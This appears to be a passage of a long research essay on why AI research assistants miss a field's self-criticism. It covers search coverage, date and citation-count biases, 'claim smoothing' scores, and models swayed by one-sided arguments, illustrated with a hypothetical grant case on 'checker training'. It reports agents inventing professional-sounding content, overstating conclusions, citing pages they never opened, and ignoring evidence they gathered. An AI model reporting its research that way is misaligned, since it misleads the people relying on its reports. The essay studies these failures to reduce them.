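Search systems also had trouble finding papers that make comparisons. Three specialised systems searched for papers showing that autonomous robots outperform human remote control, and none found any of the nine relevant papers. Much self-criticism is comparative, such as the 2025 finding that sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes. A search for papers on sparse autoencoders could easily return dozens of others before that one.

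Search is only part of what goes wrong in finished reports. In *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?*, the OPPO AI Agent Team (2025) wrote a benchmark called FINDER and used about 1,000 agent reports to build DEFT, a list of 14 kinds of failure. Retrieval accounted for 33.1% of all recorded failures. Gathering too little outside information made up 16.3% of the total, and failing to cross-check important or conflicting information another 8.7%. The most common single failure, at 19%, was making up content that sounded professional, which better search alone would not fix.

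### What the index leaves out

No query can find a page that the search tool doesn't cover. ScholarQuest's library contains only papers from the preprint server arXiv, and its search tools match titles and abstracts. An agent using it could not have found the Google DeepMind team's forum post on autoencoders. It would also miss a doubt that appears only in the body of a paper.

Commercial academic tools also miss sources. Several use the Semantic Scholar index, which can lack monographs and textbooks, as Tay notes in *What Academic "Deep Research" Is Really For*. General web tools search more widely, but in Tay's experience they were far more likely to invent references. Tay was writing just after GPT-5 came out, so that difference may have shrunk. An academic tool alone is a poor choice for a field like alignment, where much of the argument happens on forums.

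Assistants can miss self-criticism that is behind paywalls or in forums and comment threads, though nobody seems to have measured how much. When a paper is paywalled, an assistant usually gets only the abstract, which presents the results and has little room for doubts. When the assistant opens a forum post, its browsing tool may extract the main text and discard the comments. For the 2023 post against interpretability, the assistant would then see the attack but none of the replies from Ngo, Greenblatt and Shah.

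A search can miss criticism it could otherwise find because the criticism is worded differently from the query. This happens with papers as well as lists of open problems. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* and *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* all describe serious weaknesses in the field's methods, but none has "criticism", "flaw" or "failure" in its title. Researchers who change their minds tend to write about "lessons", "updates" and "new directions" instead.

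### A procedure for searching an unfamiliar field

The steps below use the officer's case and assume that the group's three papers from 2023 founded the invented field, here called "checker training". Experiments on some kind of search support each step marked "tested", though none involved searching for self-criticism.

1. *Name the founding papers and main groups (tested in part).* The assistant runs a few short queries, such as "checker training", and lists the three papers, their authors and two rival groups. It notes which names it remembered and which it found, so that it can see how much of its picture comes from training. The evidence favours short queries. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail*, gave an agent 540 descriptions of papers to identify. When they told it to search with the full description, the right paper appeared in its results 38% of the time.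 With short keyword queries the figure was 88%. Correct answers rose much less, from 18% to 25%, partly because the agent often never looked inside the paper.

2. *Follow later citations to those papers (tested).* Citation links don't depend on wording, so they can lead to a critic who uses different terms. Sahu and colleagues raised the share of relevant papers found from below 20% to above 80% by following reference lists from paper to paper. They needed around 10,000 candidates per search to get there, and the first 100 held only 22%. Reference lists also lead backwards in time. To find critics, the assistant has to go forwards, to the papers that cite the founders, and it must pick among them without simply taking the famous ones. Here it finds the two outside experiments in which the checker fell behind. It also finds a 2024 workshop paper reporting that checkers react to writing style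 more than to mistakes.

3. *Search for the founders' own later statements (untested).* The assistant combines each founder's name with recent years and with words like "update" or "lessons", and looks through lab blogs, forum profiles, talk transcripts and acknowledgements. This turns up the 2025 post. The history of interpretability supports the step, since both Charbel-Raphaël's second thoughts and the change of direction by Nanda's team were later statements by people an assistant could already have named.

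4. *Search for failed replications, negative results and changes of mind (tested in part).* The assistant runs these queries separately from its general ones. *MOLDCAST* cites earlier work on fact-checking in which separate searches for supporting and refuting evidence found more of the relevant documents. Keyword search is the better tool here, with phrases such as "no better than", "did not transfer" and "we no longer think". The system in *Negation is Not Semantic* takes 1,000 keyword matches when it wants contradictions, against 100 when it wants support, and then filters them for phrases of denial. For checker training, this step finds a rival group's failed attempt to repeat one of the 2023 results.

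5. *Find the reply to each critique (untested).* For each objection, the assistant checks later work by the people criticised, the papers that cite the critique and any comments below it. It discovers that the founders accepted the two outside experiments in their 2025 post, and that they answered the workshop paper with a new test in which every text had the same style. Nobody seems to have answered the failed replication, so the assistant records "no reply found", which is a weaker claim than "no reply exists".

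6. *Stop when new queries yield no new objection (untested).* The assistant keeps a list of distinct objections and counts the queries since the last addition. Two pages making the same point count as one objection.

Adding a line to the assistant's instructions is not always enough for step 4, because finding counter-evidence helps little if the model handles it badly. Xiao and Yu told agents that had received a wrong suggestion to search for evidence against their leading hypothesis. Accuracy rose by 23 points for Qwen3-Next and 30 for GLM-5, but MiniMax M2.5 became 10.5 points less accurate even though it opened more counter-evidence than before.

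It may also help to start step 4 in a fresh session. Xiao and Yu gave agents a history of ten searches along a dead end and compared it with an equally long history of irrelevant searches. Eight of the nine models were less likely to change approach after the dead end. For seven of them the difference was 4–17 percentage points, but Qwen3-Next changed approach in only 23.5% of trials, against 87% after the irrelevant history. It made no detectable difference whether the agent believed the earlier work was its own or someone else's, so a new session may have the same problem if it begins by reading the old session's notes.

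The stopping rule needs care because agents tend to stop searching too early. If each query independently has a probability *p* of finding a particular objection, the chance that *k* queries all miss it is (1 − *p*)^*k*. When *p* is 0.2, the chance of missing it is 33% after five queries and 11% after ten. Rewording a failed query gives almost no independent information, so the assistant should count only queries that differ in kind, such as a citation search, an author search and a forum search. If the tool doesn't cover the page containing the objection, *p* is zero, and even a hundred empty queries are no evidence that the objection doesn't exist.

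Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by taking two samples and counting how many animals appear in both. An assistant could use the same method to estimate how many objections its searches have missed. Suppose the citation search finds eight objections to checker training, the keyword search finds six, and four appear in both. The estimated total is 8 × 6 ÷ 4 = 12. The assistant has found ten different objections, so about two are probably still missing. This estimate will usually be too low, because both searches tend to find the well-known objections and miss the obscure ones.

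Whatever rule it uses, the assistant should give the officer a list of its queries and the sites it searched. "No serious internal criticism found" is weak evidence if the assistant ran only three queries on an index of abstracts, and stronger if it ran forty varied queries, including some on the group's own forum.

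## How dates and fame distort which criticism is chosen

The assistant in the officer's case has found ten objections to checker training, but its report has room for about four. The order it puts them in can change the verdict. In *Search Shapes Conclusions*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave two open models 200 medical questions, each with a fixed set of studies, and let them search for four rounds. They listed either the supporting or the opposing evidence first. Changing the order moved the average of what the models read by about 0.24 on a scale from −1 (all the evidence points one way) to 1 (all of it points the other way).

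Dates and citation counts are easy to rank by, and models can use them even when nobody asks them to. Whether models favour older or newer work depends on the task. When citing from memory, they tend to pick older work than people do, but when ranking dated passages, they can favour the newer ones.

### Citing from memory

In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the first tendency by having models replace sentences that contained citations. They removed these sentences one at a time from 1,746 papers from three language-processing conferences in 2025. For each gap, they gave a model the sentences on either side, the section heading, the paper's title, venue and year, and the number of works cited in the missing sentence. The model had to write a replacement that cited the same number of real papers. Six models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, did this for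 up to 64,000 gaps. All the papers came out after the models' training data ended, so no model could have memorised the missing sentences.

Another model then classified each sentence as supporting, contrasting with or just mentioning the cited work. Contrasting citations made up 19% of the human citations but only 10.7–17.2% of the models'. When the human sentence was contrasting, the model's replacement was also contrasting in just 34.6–50.6% of cases and supporting in 12.5–31.1%. The opposite change, from supporting to contrasting, happened only 3.6–7.6% of the time.

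In one gap, the human authors cited Riemer and colleagues for the finding that language models fail at a practical form of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think. GPT-5.1 instead cited a 2023 paper by Kosinski and wrote that models can show theory of mind. Readers of GPT-5.1's version would not learn from it that researchers disagreed.

Sensible guessing could explain some of the lack of criticism, but not why five of the six models wrote more supporting citations than people did, up to 41%. About 60% of human citations are plain mentions, so a model should usually write a mention when it's unclear what belongs in a gap. That would reduce support as well as criticism, since supporting citations were about as common as contrasting ones in the human text (21%).

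The models also chose older papers than people did. When people cited a work to disagree with it, the work was 2.25 years old on average, compared with 2.93 years for supporting citations and 3.07 for mentions. The works in the models' contrasting citations were 1.6 to 3.3 years older than those in people's, a wider gap than for the other two kinds. Training cut-offs must explain some of this, because a model's training data can't include papers that appeared after its training. But when Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison using only works from before 2024, which every model's training data could have included, the age gap was still 0.4 to 1.0 years wider for contrasting citations than for the rest.

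A model may also give an outdated fact even though it can produce the current one. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) found this in four open-weight models, at rates of 4–10% depending on the model. In these cases, the model gave the current fact when the prompt included a cue about time.

Live web search did not lead GPT-5.1 to choose more contrasting citations. The team tested the model on 599 gaps, chosen so that a third of the human citations were contrasting. Contrasting citations made up 10.9% of the model's choices from memory and 10.2% with search. The test measured only tone, so search may still have led the model to newer papers.

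The study has several limits. Its papers come from one fast-moving discipline, and newer models have since superseded all six that it used. Its "contrasting" category includes rival methods that a paper only outperformed, which is milder than criticism. Three people labelled 90 of the human sentences, and the judge's agreement with their majority was 0.60, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. However, their majority votes also showed a softer tone, with 26% of the human sentences labelled contrasting, against 18% of GPT-5.1's replacements.

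In *Who Gets Cited?*, He (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Algaba and colleagues that found the opposite preference on age, with models favouring more recent work as well as highly cited work. The results may differ because the human baselines differ. Language-processing researchers mostly cite work that is two or three years old, so almost any model working from memory will seem to favour older work by comparison.

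An assistant that relies on memory to check whether citations are real may also reject genuine recent sources. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested models as citation checkers. In one comparison, four of the nine models flagged genuine citations as false more often on newer papers, by 35–62 percentage points. Such a checker might delete the 2025 post in which the founders of checker training changed their minds.

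### Choosing among dated pages

An assistant with a search tool mostly chooses among pages it has retrieved, many of them dated. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested whether dates sway the choice. They had seven models rank 100 passages by relevance, then dated the bottom passage 2025, the next one up 2024, and so on to 1926 for the top passage, and had the models rank them again. In every model the top ten became newer, by an average of 0.8 to 4.78 years depending on the model.

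The false dates were one year apart, so a shift of 4.78 years means the new top ten came from an average of 4.78 places further down the list. The top ten also started with the oldest dates, so any reshuffling would have made it newer.

A second test avoids this problem. Four open models each chose the more relevant of two passages that human judges had rated equally relevant. The researchers then dated the chosen passage 1980 and the other 2025, and on average the models changed their choice in 9–25% of pairs. All the models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, and the larger ones were generally less affected, so the numbers are now mainly of historical interest.

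A newer experiment, *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026), found large date effects in open-weight models but only small ones in two leading commercial models. It tested answers rather than rankings. The researchers gave models an older and a newer version of a Wikipedia page and asked, for example, which team the ice hockey player Jordan Harris played for in July 2025. Each version carried the date of its last revision, which showed that the newer one was right. Each also carried the date someone had saved the copy, called the collection date, which should not affect the answer.

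In one condition, the newer version's collection date matched the question's date, and the older version's was a day later. In the other, the researchers swapped the two dates. The swap cut the accuracy of five open-weight models by 37.6 to 51.4 percentage points, and telling the models to ignore collection dates hardly helped. The effect on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 was small.

The effect came mainly from a collection date that matched or nearly matched the question's date, not from a simple preference for the new, since the older version also gained when the other collection date was the day before the question's date. Browsing tools sometimes record when they fetched a page, which could cause the same error in a research assistant. Suppose the officer asks what checker training can do as of 5 December 2026, and the assistant fetches a 2023 paper that day but saved its copy of the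 2025 post the day before. A weaker model might then treat the 2023 prediction as the group's current view.

AI products that search the web seem to cite newer pages than a traditional search engine returns. *Navigating the Shift* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared three of these products with Google on questions about consumer goods. For cars, the median age of the pages cited was 148 to 217 days across the AI products, compared with 493 days for Google's results. Many pages had no usable date, and the comparison can't show whether the models selected newer pages or their search tools mostly returned newer ones. *SurveyAgent-HKA* (2026) reports a similar pattern in research. Systems that write literature surveys by retrieving papers on similar topics tended to pick recent papers with few citations.

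A single report could have both biases. If the assistant writes a paragraph on criticism from memory, its examples may be several years old. If it then fills gaps from search results, it may choose the newest pages whether or not they matter.

### How fame affects the choice

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten small and mid-sized models, without search tools, for papers in four academic fields. Among the references that existed, the median citation count ranged from 359 to 1,132 across models, while the median paper in those fields has 50 to 100 citations. This gap overstates the bias toward highly cited papers, because the prompts asked for important papers or significant advances, and good answers to those prompts would also be cited well above the median.

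Naser could not match 74.1% of the references to a real paper when the prompts asked for recent work, compared with 55.0% when they asked for older, foundational work. An assistant working from memory is thus less reliable on recent papers, where it would need to look for a field's latest self-critiques.

One of the audit's remedies, checking whether several models give the same reference, could make the fame problem worse. References that three or more models gave were real 95.6% of the time, compared with 16.5% for those that only one model gave, so the check is a good way to catch invented papers. But the papers that several models give are presumably the famous ones, so an assistant that kept only those would lose most obscure self-critiques.

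Critiques are rarely as famous as the work they criticise. In the papers that Liu and colleagues studied, the works people cited to disagree with had 322 citations on average, against 583 for works they cited in support. The models' preference for famous papers was strongest in supporting citations, where DeepSeek's choices had about 4.5 times as many citations as people's. The difference was much smaller in citations made to disagree, and two models chose less-cited work than people did. If the same holds when an assistant judges a field, it will defend the research programme with its best-known papers and criticise it with older and less prominent ones.

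The type of website matters too. *Navigating the Shift* found that, for questions about consumer electronics, forums and other community sites made up 34% of Google's sources but only 8% of GPT-4o's and 1% of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's. The same pattern in alignment research would exclude a lot of self-criticism, though it may be sensible for someone buying headphones.

Hiding citation counts from the model may not be enough to stop it from favouring a few papers. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed eleven models random sets of 30 papers from a pool of 120 on one machine-learning topic. They kept the real titles and abstracts, invented the authors, shuffled the years and hid the citation counts. Each model could cite up to ten papers per set. The most popular tenth of the papers received 23.3–30.2% of all citations, against 15.6% if the models had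 chosen at random, and the models largely agreed on the favourites. Even the best mixture of models kept 55% of the excess over random choice, so using models from several companies would only partly help.

Eight experts who did the same task showed no such pattern, but one person completed 41 of their 53 sets, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds. The pool also excluded very famous and very obscure papers, and nobody checked whether critical papers did worse than others. Still, the models must have been responding to something in the titles and abstracts, which an assistant can't avoid seeing.

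### Why a freshness score does not solve the problem

Some search systems handle dates with an explicit formula. A common choice is a half-life, the time it takes for a document to lose half its score:

score = relevance × 0.5^(age ÷ half-life)

Suppose that in December 2023 the rival group in the officer's case reported its failed attempt to repeat a 2023 result. The report is now three years old and has a relevance of 0.9. A conference round-up from September 2026, three months old, mentions checker training in passing and has a relevance of 0.3. With a half-life of one year, the failed replication scores 0.9 × 0.5³, or about 0.11. The round-up scores 0.3 × 0.5^0.25, or about 0.25, so it ranks well above the failed replication.

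A longer half-life would raise the replication's score, which overtakes the round-up's at a half-life of about 21 months. But the group's original prediction is also from 2023, so the prediction's score would rise by about as much. The formula scores an old objection that nobody has answered the same way as an old claim that its authors have withdrawn.

The result also depends on how the designer combines the two numbers. *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG* (2025) adds them, by default weighting similarity at 70% and freshness at 30%. With those weights and a one-year half-life, the replication scores higher, 0.67 to 0.46. The officer would never know that the most serious objection depended on whether the designer added the numbers or multiplied them.

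*Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) multiplies similarity by freshness but gives different facts different shelf lives. In its medical example, a fact about a patient's cancer treatment has a shelf life of 98 days, since doctors often change a patient's drugs. This makes sense for facts that go out of date at a fairly steady rate, but an objection to a research programme stands until someone answers it, which might take a week or never happen.

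There is also some direct evidence against ranking by date or fame. *Local Citation Recommendation Without Graph Signals* (2026) ranked papers by topic similarity and tested how well the ranking recovered the works that review articles had cited. Adding either recency or citation counts to the ranking, at a range of weights, generally made the results worse.

### Following each objection to its latest reply

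A better rule is to follow each objection from its first statement to the latest reply and report where it stands now. Lawyers do something similar with citators, which list later rulings on a case and show whether a court has overruled it. The assistant uses dates only to put the events in order, and gives the most space to objections that are still open and would change the verdict if they were right.

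For checker training, the record might look like this:

| Objection | First stated | Latest development found | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The checker falls behind stronger models | 2024, in two outside experiments | The founders withdrew their prediction in 2025 | Conceded |
| Checkers react to writing style more than to mistakes | 2024, in a workshop paper | The founders ran a new test with a uniform style | Answered; the critics have not responded |
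| A 2023 result does not replicate | December 2023, by a rival group | None | Open; no reply found |
| Few real tasks break into small steps | 2025, in a comment on the founders' post | The founders agreed for some tasks in 2026 | Partly conceded |

A ranking by fame would probably put the two outside experiments first, although they no longer count against what the group proposes to do. A ranking by recency would put the failed replication near the bottom. Based on the record, the officer should ask the group about the replication and about how many useful tasks break into small steps.

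The assistant should track individual objections rather than whole documents, because objections in the same document can hold up differently over time. For example, Charbel-Raphaël's 2023 post against interpretability contains one claim that its author has largely dropped and another that a 2026 experiment strengthened, so no single score for the post could be right about both.

The record should give the dates when people made their statements. The date when a tool fetched a page is no use for this, and the "last updated" date is often no better, because fixing a typo can reset it, as Fang and colleagues point out.

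This rule could bring back the bias towards new material. If the assistant always sides with the latest reply, a well-staffed group can settle any dispute in its favour by answering last. The assistant has to read the reply and judge whether it deals with the point. It should also record whether the critic accepted the reply, which is why the second row of the table uses "answered" rather than "resolved".

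The rule also adds a lot of work, since every objection needs its own search for replies. With ten objections and limited time, the assistant could start with those that would change the recommendation if they were still open.

Nobody seems to have tested this method on criticism of a research field. The nearest experiment is in *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action* (Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat, 2026), which presents a ledger for decisions that a model makes now but carries out later. Each entry holds the relevant dates, the evidence and "watch conditions", which describe news that should reopen the decision. In simulated streams of decisions, five models acted on decisive news once it reached them, so accuracy depended largely on whether the ledger delivered it. Most of the remaining errors were about when a change took effect. These results suggest that finding the reply to a criticism may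 be harder than using it, although a reply in a forum argument is seldom as clear as simulated news.

A ledger would help the officer because a foundation may approve a grant months before paying it. If the foundation decides in December 2026 and pays in March 2027, the assistant could use the time between to watch for a reply from the founders about the failed replication and for any new attempt to repeat the 2023 result.

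## How mixed evidence becomes a one-sided verdict

Suppose the assistant in the officer's case finds the 2025 post in which the founders narrowed their programme to tasks that break into small steps. It cites the post and writes, "Checker training does not scale, as its founders now accept." The citation is real and the sentence is partly true, but the officer won't learn from it about the tasks that break into small steps, which the group wants money to study.

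Evidence that a search has found can still drop out of the report. The assistant may cite a page without opening it, leave out the conditions attached to a result, or ignore what it read when it reaches a conclusion.

### Measuring smoothing

Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, use "smoothing" for drawing a conclusion that is stronger or broader than the body of evidence warrants, though some of that evidence supports at least part of it. A fact-checker who looks for one supporting source per claim will usually let a smoothed claim pass.

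Their method, SmoothScore, uses language models to carry out five steps:

1. *Extract the main conclusions.* A model copies out the report's main verdicts, typically four to eight, with any hedges that stand next to them. Without the hedges, a careful claim would look overconfident.
2. *Read every cited document twice.* One pass collects evidence for each claim. A separate sceptical pass collects evidence against it, limitations that the claim already admits, and successes of rival methods.
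3. *List the aspects.* The model lists the topics on which the documents bear on the claim and merges duplicates. For checker training, one aspect might be "tasks that break into small steps".
4. *Sort the evidence.* Each quotation goes under its aspect, whichever side it supports, so that the judge can compare like with like.
5. *Score the claim.* An LLM judge looks for the smallest repair that would make the claim faithful to the evidence. A claim scores 1 if it needs no repair, 2 if it needs a caveat, and 3 if its scope or confidence has to change. It scores 4 if the conclusion has to become much narrower or openly mixed, and 5 if it needs replacing.

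The researchers count a score of 3 or more as material smoothing and 4 or more as severe. The sentence about checker training would probably score 3, because it is defensible only with a narrower scope.

They tested seven systems on 125 questions from four datasets. In the table below, the middle column gives the range across the datasets, and the last column covers only the largest, ResearcherBench, which asks about current AI research.

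| System | Claims materially smoothed | Cited pages opened |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 23–32% | 19% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25–27% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45–54% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46–60% | 2% |
| DR Tulu (open model) | 59–68% | under 1% |
| QUEST (open model) | 55–73% | 74% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% | unknown |

Every system smoothed at least 22% of its claims on every dataset. Gemini Deep Research severely smoothed 22–35% of its claims, though scores of 5 were rare for nearly every system. Most smoothed claims were therefore partly true, which makes them hard for readers to spot.

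The researchers describe three recurring patterns. In *unsupported composition*, a report joins separate findings into a conclusion that nobody tested. In *scope expansion*, it drops the conditions under which a result held. In *premature closure*, it uses phrases such as "definitively proves" about an open question.

Claude Sonnet 5 produced an example of scope expansion when it compared two ways of training a language model. In a claim that scored 4, it wrote that reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, generalises to new situations, while supervised fine-tuning, which has the model imitate examples, tends to memorise. The report's own sources included direct evidence that fine-tuning can generalise too and sometimes does better.

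Smoothing seemed worse when the system had to say which of two approaches was more promising, perhaps because it dropped qualifications to justify its choice. The officer's question about whether to fund the group also requires a choice, so it may carry the same risk.

Two of the researchers scored 73 claims by hand, without knowing which system had written them. The judge gave the same score as the first researcher on 56% of the claims and came within one point on 93%. The two researchers agreed with each other only slightly more often (58% and 96%).

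The exact rates are still uncertain. The first annotator agreed with only 62% of the judge's "materially smoothed" labels. The gap between Luna and Gemini was also larger in the judge's scores (1.33 points) than in the annotator's (0.75). Two other judge models gave higher scores overall but ranked the three systems in this sample in the same order, so the ranking is better supported than the percentages.

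SmoothScore's main limit for finding missing self-critiques is that it covers only the documents a report cites. The first report the officer received never mentioned the 2025 post, so SmoothScore could not have penalised the omission. An assistant could even improve its score by citing fewer critics.

Xiao and colleagues offer a partial remedy by estimating what a whole pool of documents supports from the few that an agent opened. Their method predicts which side each document supports, then corrects the predictions using the opened documents. It gives extra weight to documents the agent was unlikely to choose, as pollsters do with people who rarely answer the phone. In 216 searches by a publicly available agent, this cut the error by 60% compared with averaging the opened documents. However, the method needs a fixed pool and a record of the agent's chances of choosing each document, so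 it suits tests in a closed library better than searches of the open web.

### Citing pages without opening them

Luna opened only 19% of the documents it cited on ResearcherBench, and in 45 of its 65 reports it opened none. It worked mostly from search snippets with a median length of 585 characters. A snippet of the founders' post might include the sentence that withdraws the prediction and leave out the paragraph about small steps.

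Sonnet 5 opened only 2% of the pages it cited. This figure may understate how much it read. Anthropic's search tool returns page content in encrypted form, so Singha Roy and colleagues could not see how much text the model had received from pages it hadn't opened.

Opening the cited pages doesn't guarantee a faithful report either. QUEST opened 74% of the pages it cited and still smoothed more than half of its claims. A second model gives QUEST only an extract of each page, chosen to fit QUEST's stated goal, so the conditions on a finding may already be missing when QUEST starts writing.

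To test whether fuller reading helps, the researchers had Luna and Sonnet 5 write new reports on 61 ResearcherBench questions. In some conditions, they turned off web search and supplied the full text of every document the model's original report had cited. In some, they told the model to state the conditions behind each result, report disagreements and avoid conclusive language the sources don't justify. The table shows the share of claims that were materially smoothed.

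| Condition | Luna | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 29% | 61% |
| Web search with instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents with instructions | 12% | 25% |

Either change alone helped much less than both together. This makes sense because a model can't state a condition it has never seen, and one that has seen it may still leave it out as unimportant.

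The instructions warn against almost the same faults that SmoothScore measures, so some of the improvement may be specific to that score. The reports with both changes were also 30–40% longer. But they contained only about 10% fewer main conclusions, and the researchers' example claims became more precise. In one web-search report, Luna recommended a layered system for sharing medical data as "the most credible approach". With the documents and instructions, it still recommended the system but added that the evidence did not show that the system would eliminate the technical or legal barriers.

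An assistant may be able to get much of the benefit without reading everything in full. The researchers also had the models revise their original reports using the evidence collected in SmoothScore's two passes. Scores on expert-written marking criteria rose by 4.4 points for Luna and 12.0 for Sonnet 5. These gains were at least as large as when the models revised with the full documents, although the evidence was only a tenth to a fifth as long. An assistant could therefore run a sceptical pass over its own sources before it finishes a report, and developers could train it to do so.

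In the officer's case, the main sources are only a few papers, a post and its comments, so the assistant could read them all in full. It would make sense to start with the pages the recommendation depends on, such as the 2025 post and the failed replication.

### Counting the sides

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), an earlier audit, used a much simpler test. It classed an answer to a debate question as one-sided unless the answer contained statements both for and against. The audit put 168 debate questions to public AI products. Some questions were leading, such as one asking why alternative energy can't effectively replace fossil fuels.

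In August 2025, GPT-5's deep research mode gave one-sided answers to 54.7% of the questions, Perplexity's deep research mode to 63.1%, and Microsoft Copilot's Think Deeper mode to 94.8%. All of these products have changed since, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

A cautious tone was a poor sign of balance. The audit called an answer overconfident if it was both one-sided and worded with the highest level of confidence. None of Copilot's answers met that definition, although nearly all were one-sided.

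The test is also easy to pass, since fifty statements against checker training and one in its favour would count as balanced. And a one-sided answer is right for some questions. If the founders have conceded an objection, the assistant doesn't need to find someone who still disputes it.

Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, compare each claim with each source separately. Their method splits a report into small claims and labels every document as supporting a claim, contradicting it or being irrelevant to it. One measure is the share of claims that have sources on both sides. The other is an average across claims of this ratio:

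contradicting documents ÷ (supporting documents + contradicting documents)

The assistant scores better when it reports a disagreement between documents than when it picks a side. If its report claims that checkers keep up with stronger models, the three 2023 papers support the claim, but the two outside experiments and the 2025 post contradict it, so the ratio is 3 ÷ 6, or 0.5. If the report says instead that checkers kept up in the 2023 tests but fell behind in later ones, each document supports part of the claim. The method counts partial support as support, so the ratio falls to 0.

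Telling models to be balanced had little effect on the share of their claims that had sources on both sides. The researchers asked three models to write short reports on 100 topics with conflicting sources. Detailed instructions to hedge and point out conflicts changed the share from about 51% to 50% for GPT-5.4 Mini and from 54% to 56% for Qwen3-32B.

The measure may understate the improvement. If a model writes that one group found an effect and another didn't, the method can split the sentence into two claims that each count as conflicting. Still, the small improvement fits Luna's results, where instructions without the full documents also changed little.

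Pointing out specific conflicts worked better. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues had four models answer questions about common misconceptions, check their answers for conflicts with the search results, and then try again. Accuracy rose by one to four points. On questions where the check found a conflict, the models corrected 37–74% of their wrong answers and changed 2–4% of their right answers to wrong ones.

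One of the spoiled answers was about whether it is illegal to chew gum in Singapore. The model had correctly answered that only importing and selling gum are illegal, but it changed its answer because several authoritative-looking pages contradicted it. ConflictScore gives every document equal weight, so five blog posts repeating an outdated objection would count for more than one reply from the founders.

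ConflictScore can also miss smoothing. Singha Roy and colleagues point out that every cited source may support a claim that leaves out an important condition. For example, every paper could support the claim that checkers catch most mistakes, even if all the tests used short tasks.

### When the conclusion ignores the evidence

An assistant can open a page, notice that it matters and still write the conclusion it would have written without it. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) tested for this by editing the data behind 18 multiple-choice biology questions. For each question, they made one version without the evidence for the correct answer and another that pointed to a different answer. They then ran the same agents on every version.

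When the evidence pointed to a different answer, only 61% of runs followed it, and 30% kept the original answer. In one run without the relevant evidence, the agent had to say which gene identifies a type of cell. It named a gene that it had noticed was missing from the data, because that gene was "the only option left".

Prior knowledge seems to be a large part of the reason. The Claude agents answered 83% of the questions correctly without seeing any data. When Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with meaningless codes in ten of the tasks, these agents followed reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58%. The agents could evidently analyse the data but often relied on what they remembered when the data contradicted it.

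Most of the runs that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict, so they probably weren't distrusting data that contradict well-known biology, as a careful scientist might. Forcing the agents to choose an option also made them keep the original answer more often. When the Claude agents could answer that the data were insufficient, they gave the original answer less than half as often after the evidence was gone.

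A research programme's reputation may influence a model's verdict the way a familiar gene name can. If the model's training data described checker training as promising, or as having failed, the model might mention the 2025 post without changing its recommendation. Developers could test this by replacing the names of the programme and its researchers with invented ones and comparing the verdicts. They should also let the assistant conclude that the evidence doesn't settle the question.

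A larger study of older models found that agents often ignored evidence they had gathered. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, ran GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an open OpenAI model on scientific tasks more than 25,000 times. The agent gathered a result and carried on without using it in 68% of the reasoning records, and revised a belief because evidence had refuted it in only 26%. These figures are a rough guide, because ignoring one result in a long task may do no harm and Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the records. Neither study involved verdicts on a research field.

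### What happens when an assistant reads only critics

Searching hard for criticism can create the opposite problem. An assistant that reads ten critical pages in a row may come to agree with them only because it has read nothing else.

Retrieved arguments can change a model's answers a great deal. In *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) asked nine models to choose a side on controversial issues, first without any arguments and then with different mixtures of them. The full set had 107 issues, with human-written arguments from an educational website.

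Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, was evenly split on whether to take down historic statues. It favoured removal every time after reading only arguments for it, and opposed removal 97% of the time after reading only arguments against. Three-to-one mixtures moved it less. It favoured removal 93% of the time when most of the arguments were for it, and opposed removal 59% of the time when most were against.

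Sometimes one dissenting argument was enough to change a model's verdict. When Llama 3.1 405B was given only arguments against the Affordable Care Act, the US health-care law, it always gave a negative view of the law. With one argument in favour added, it did so only 6.7% of the time. If assistants respond similarly to research criticism, omitting one reply from the founders could reverse the verdict, and including a weak one could lead them to dismiss a sound objection.

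For each of the five models tested on the full set, even one-sided arguments made no difference on some issues. Llama 3.1 8B became 12 points more favourable to banning TikTok after reading arguments against a ban. Because the models had to pick a side, a slight change in leaning could look like a complete reversal.

*Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?* (Cisneros-Velarde, 2026) found a weaker effect with much shorter arguments. Five open models answered questions on 30 historical, political and religious topics before and after seeing a few one-sentence arguments for one side. When the models answered directly, between 3% and 53% of their opinions switched to that side, depending on the model and the format. Most opinions that started out opposed or neutral did not switch.

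When Cisneros-Velarde replaced the arguments with ones about other topics, the models agreed less often, so they were responding at least partly to what the arguments said. An assistant should change its mind when it reads a good objection, but it risks doing so without having seen the reply to it.

Longer reading can have a similar effect. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models about political issues before and after they read long texts by political and historical figures. Grok 4 changed its stated position on 27.2% of the questions and GPT-5 on 13.5%. When the six models researched the topics themselves, they changed their stated positions on only 1.7–10.8% of the questions. Their searches may have found a wider range of views. If so, an assistant told to search only for critics would lose some of that protection.

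Research may change a model's choices without changing its stated position. After doing its own research, GPT-5 changed its stated position on only 1.7% of the questions, but its choices in related tasks changed 9.9% of the time. An assistant might therefore describe a programme in the same terms as before but now recommend against funding it.

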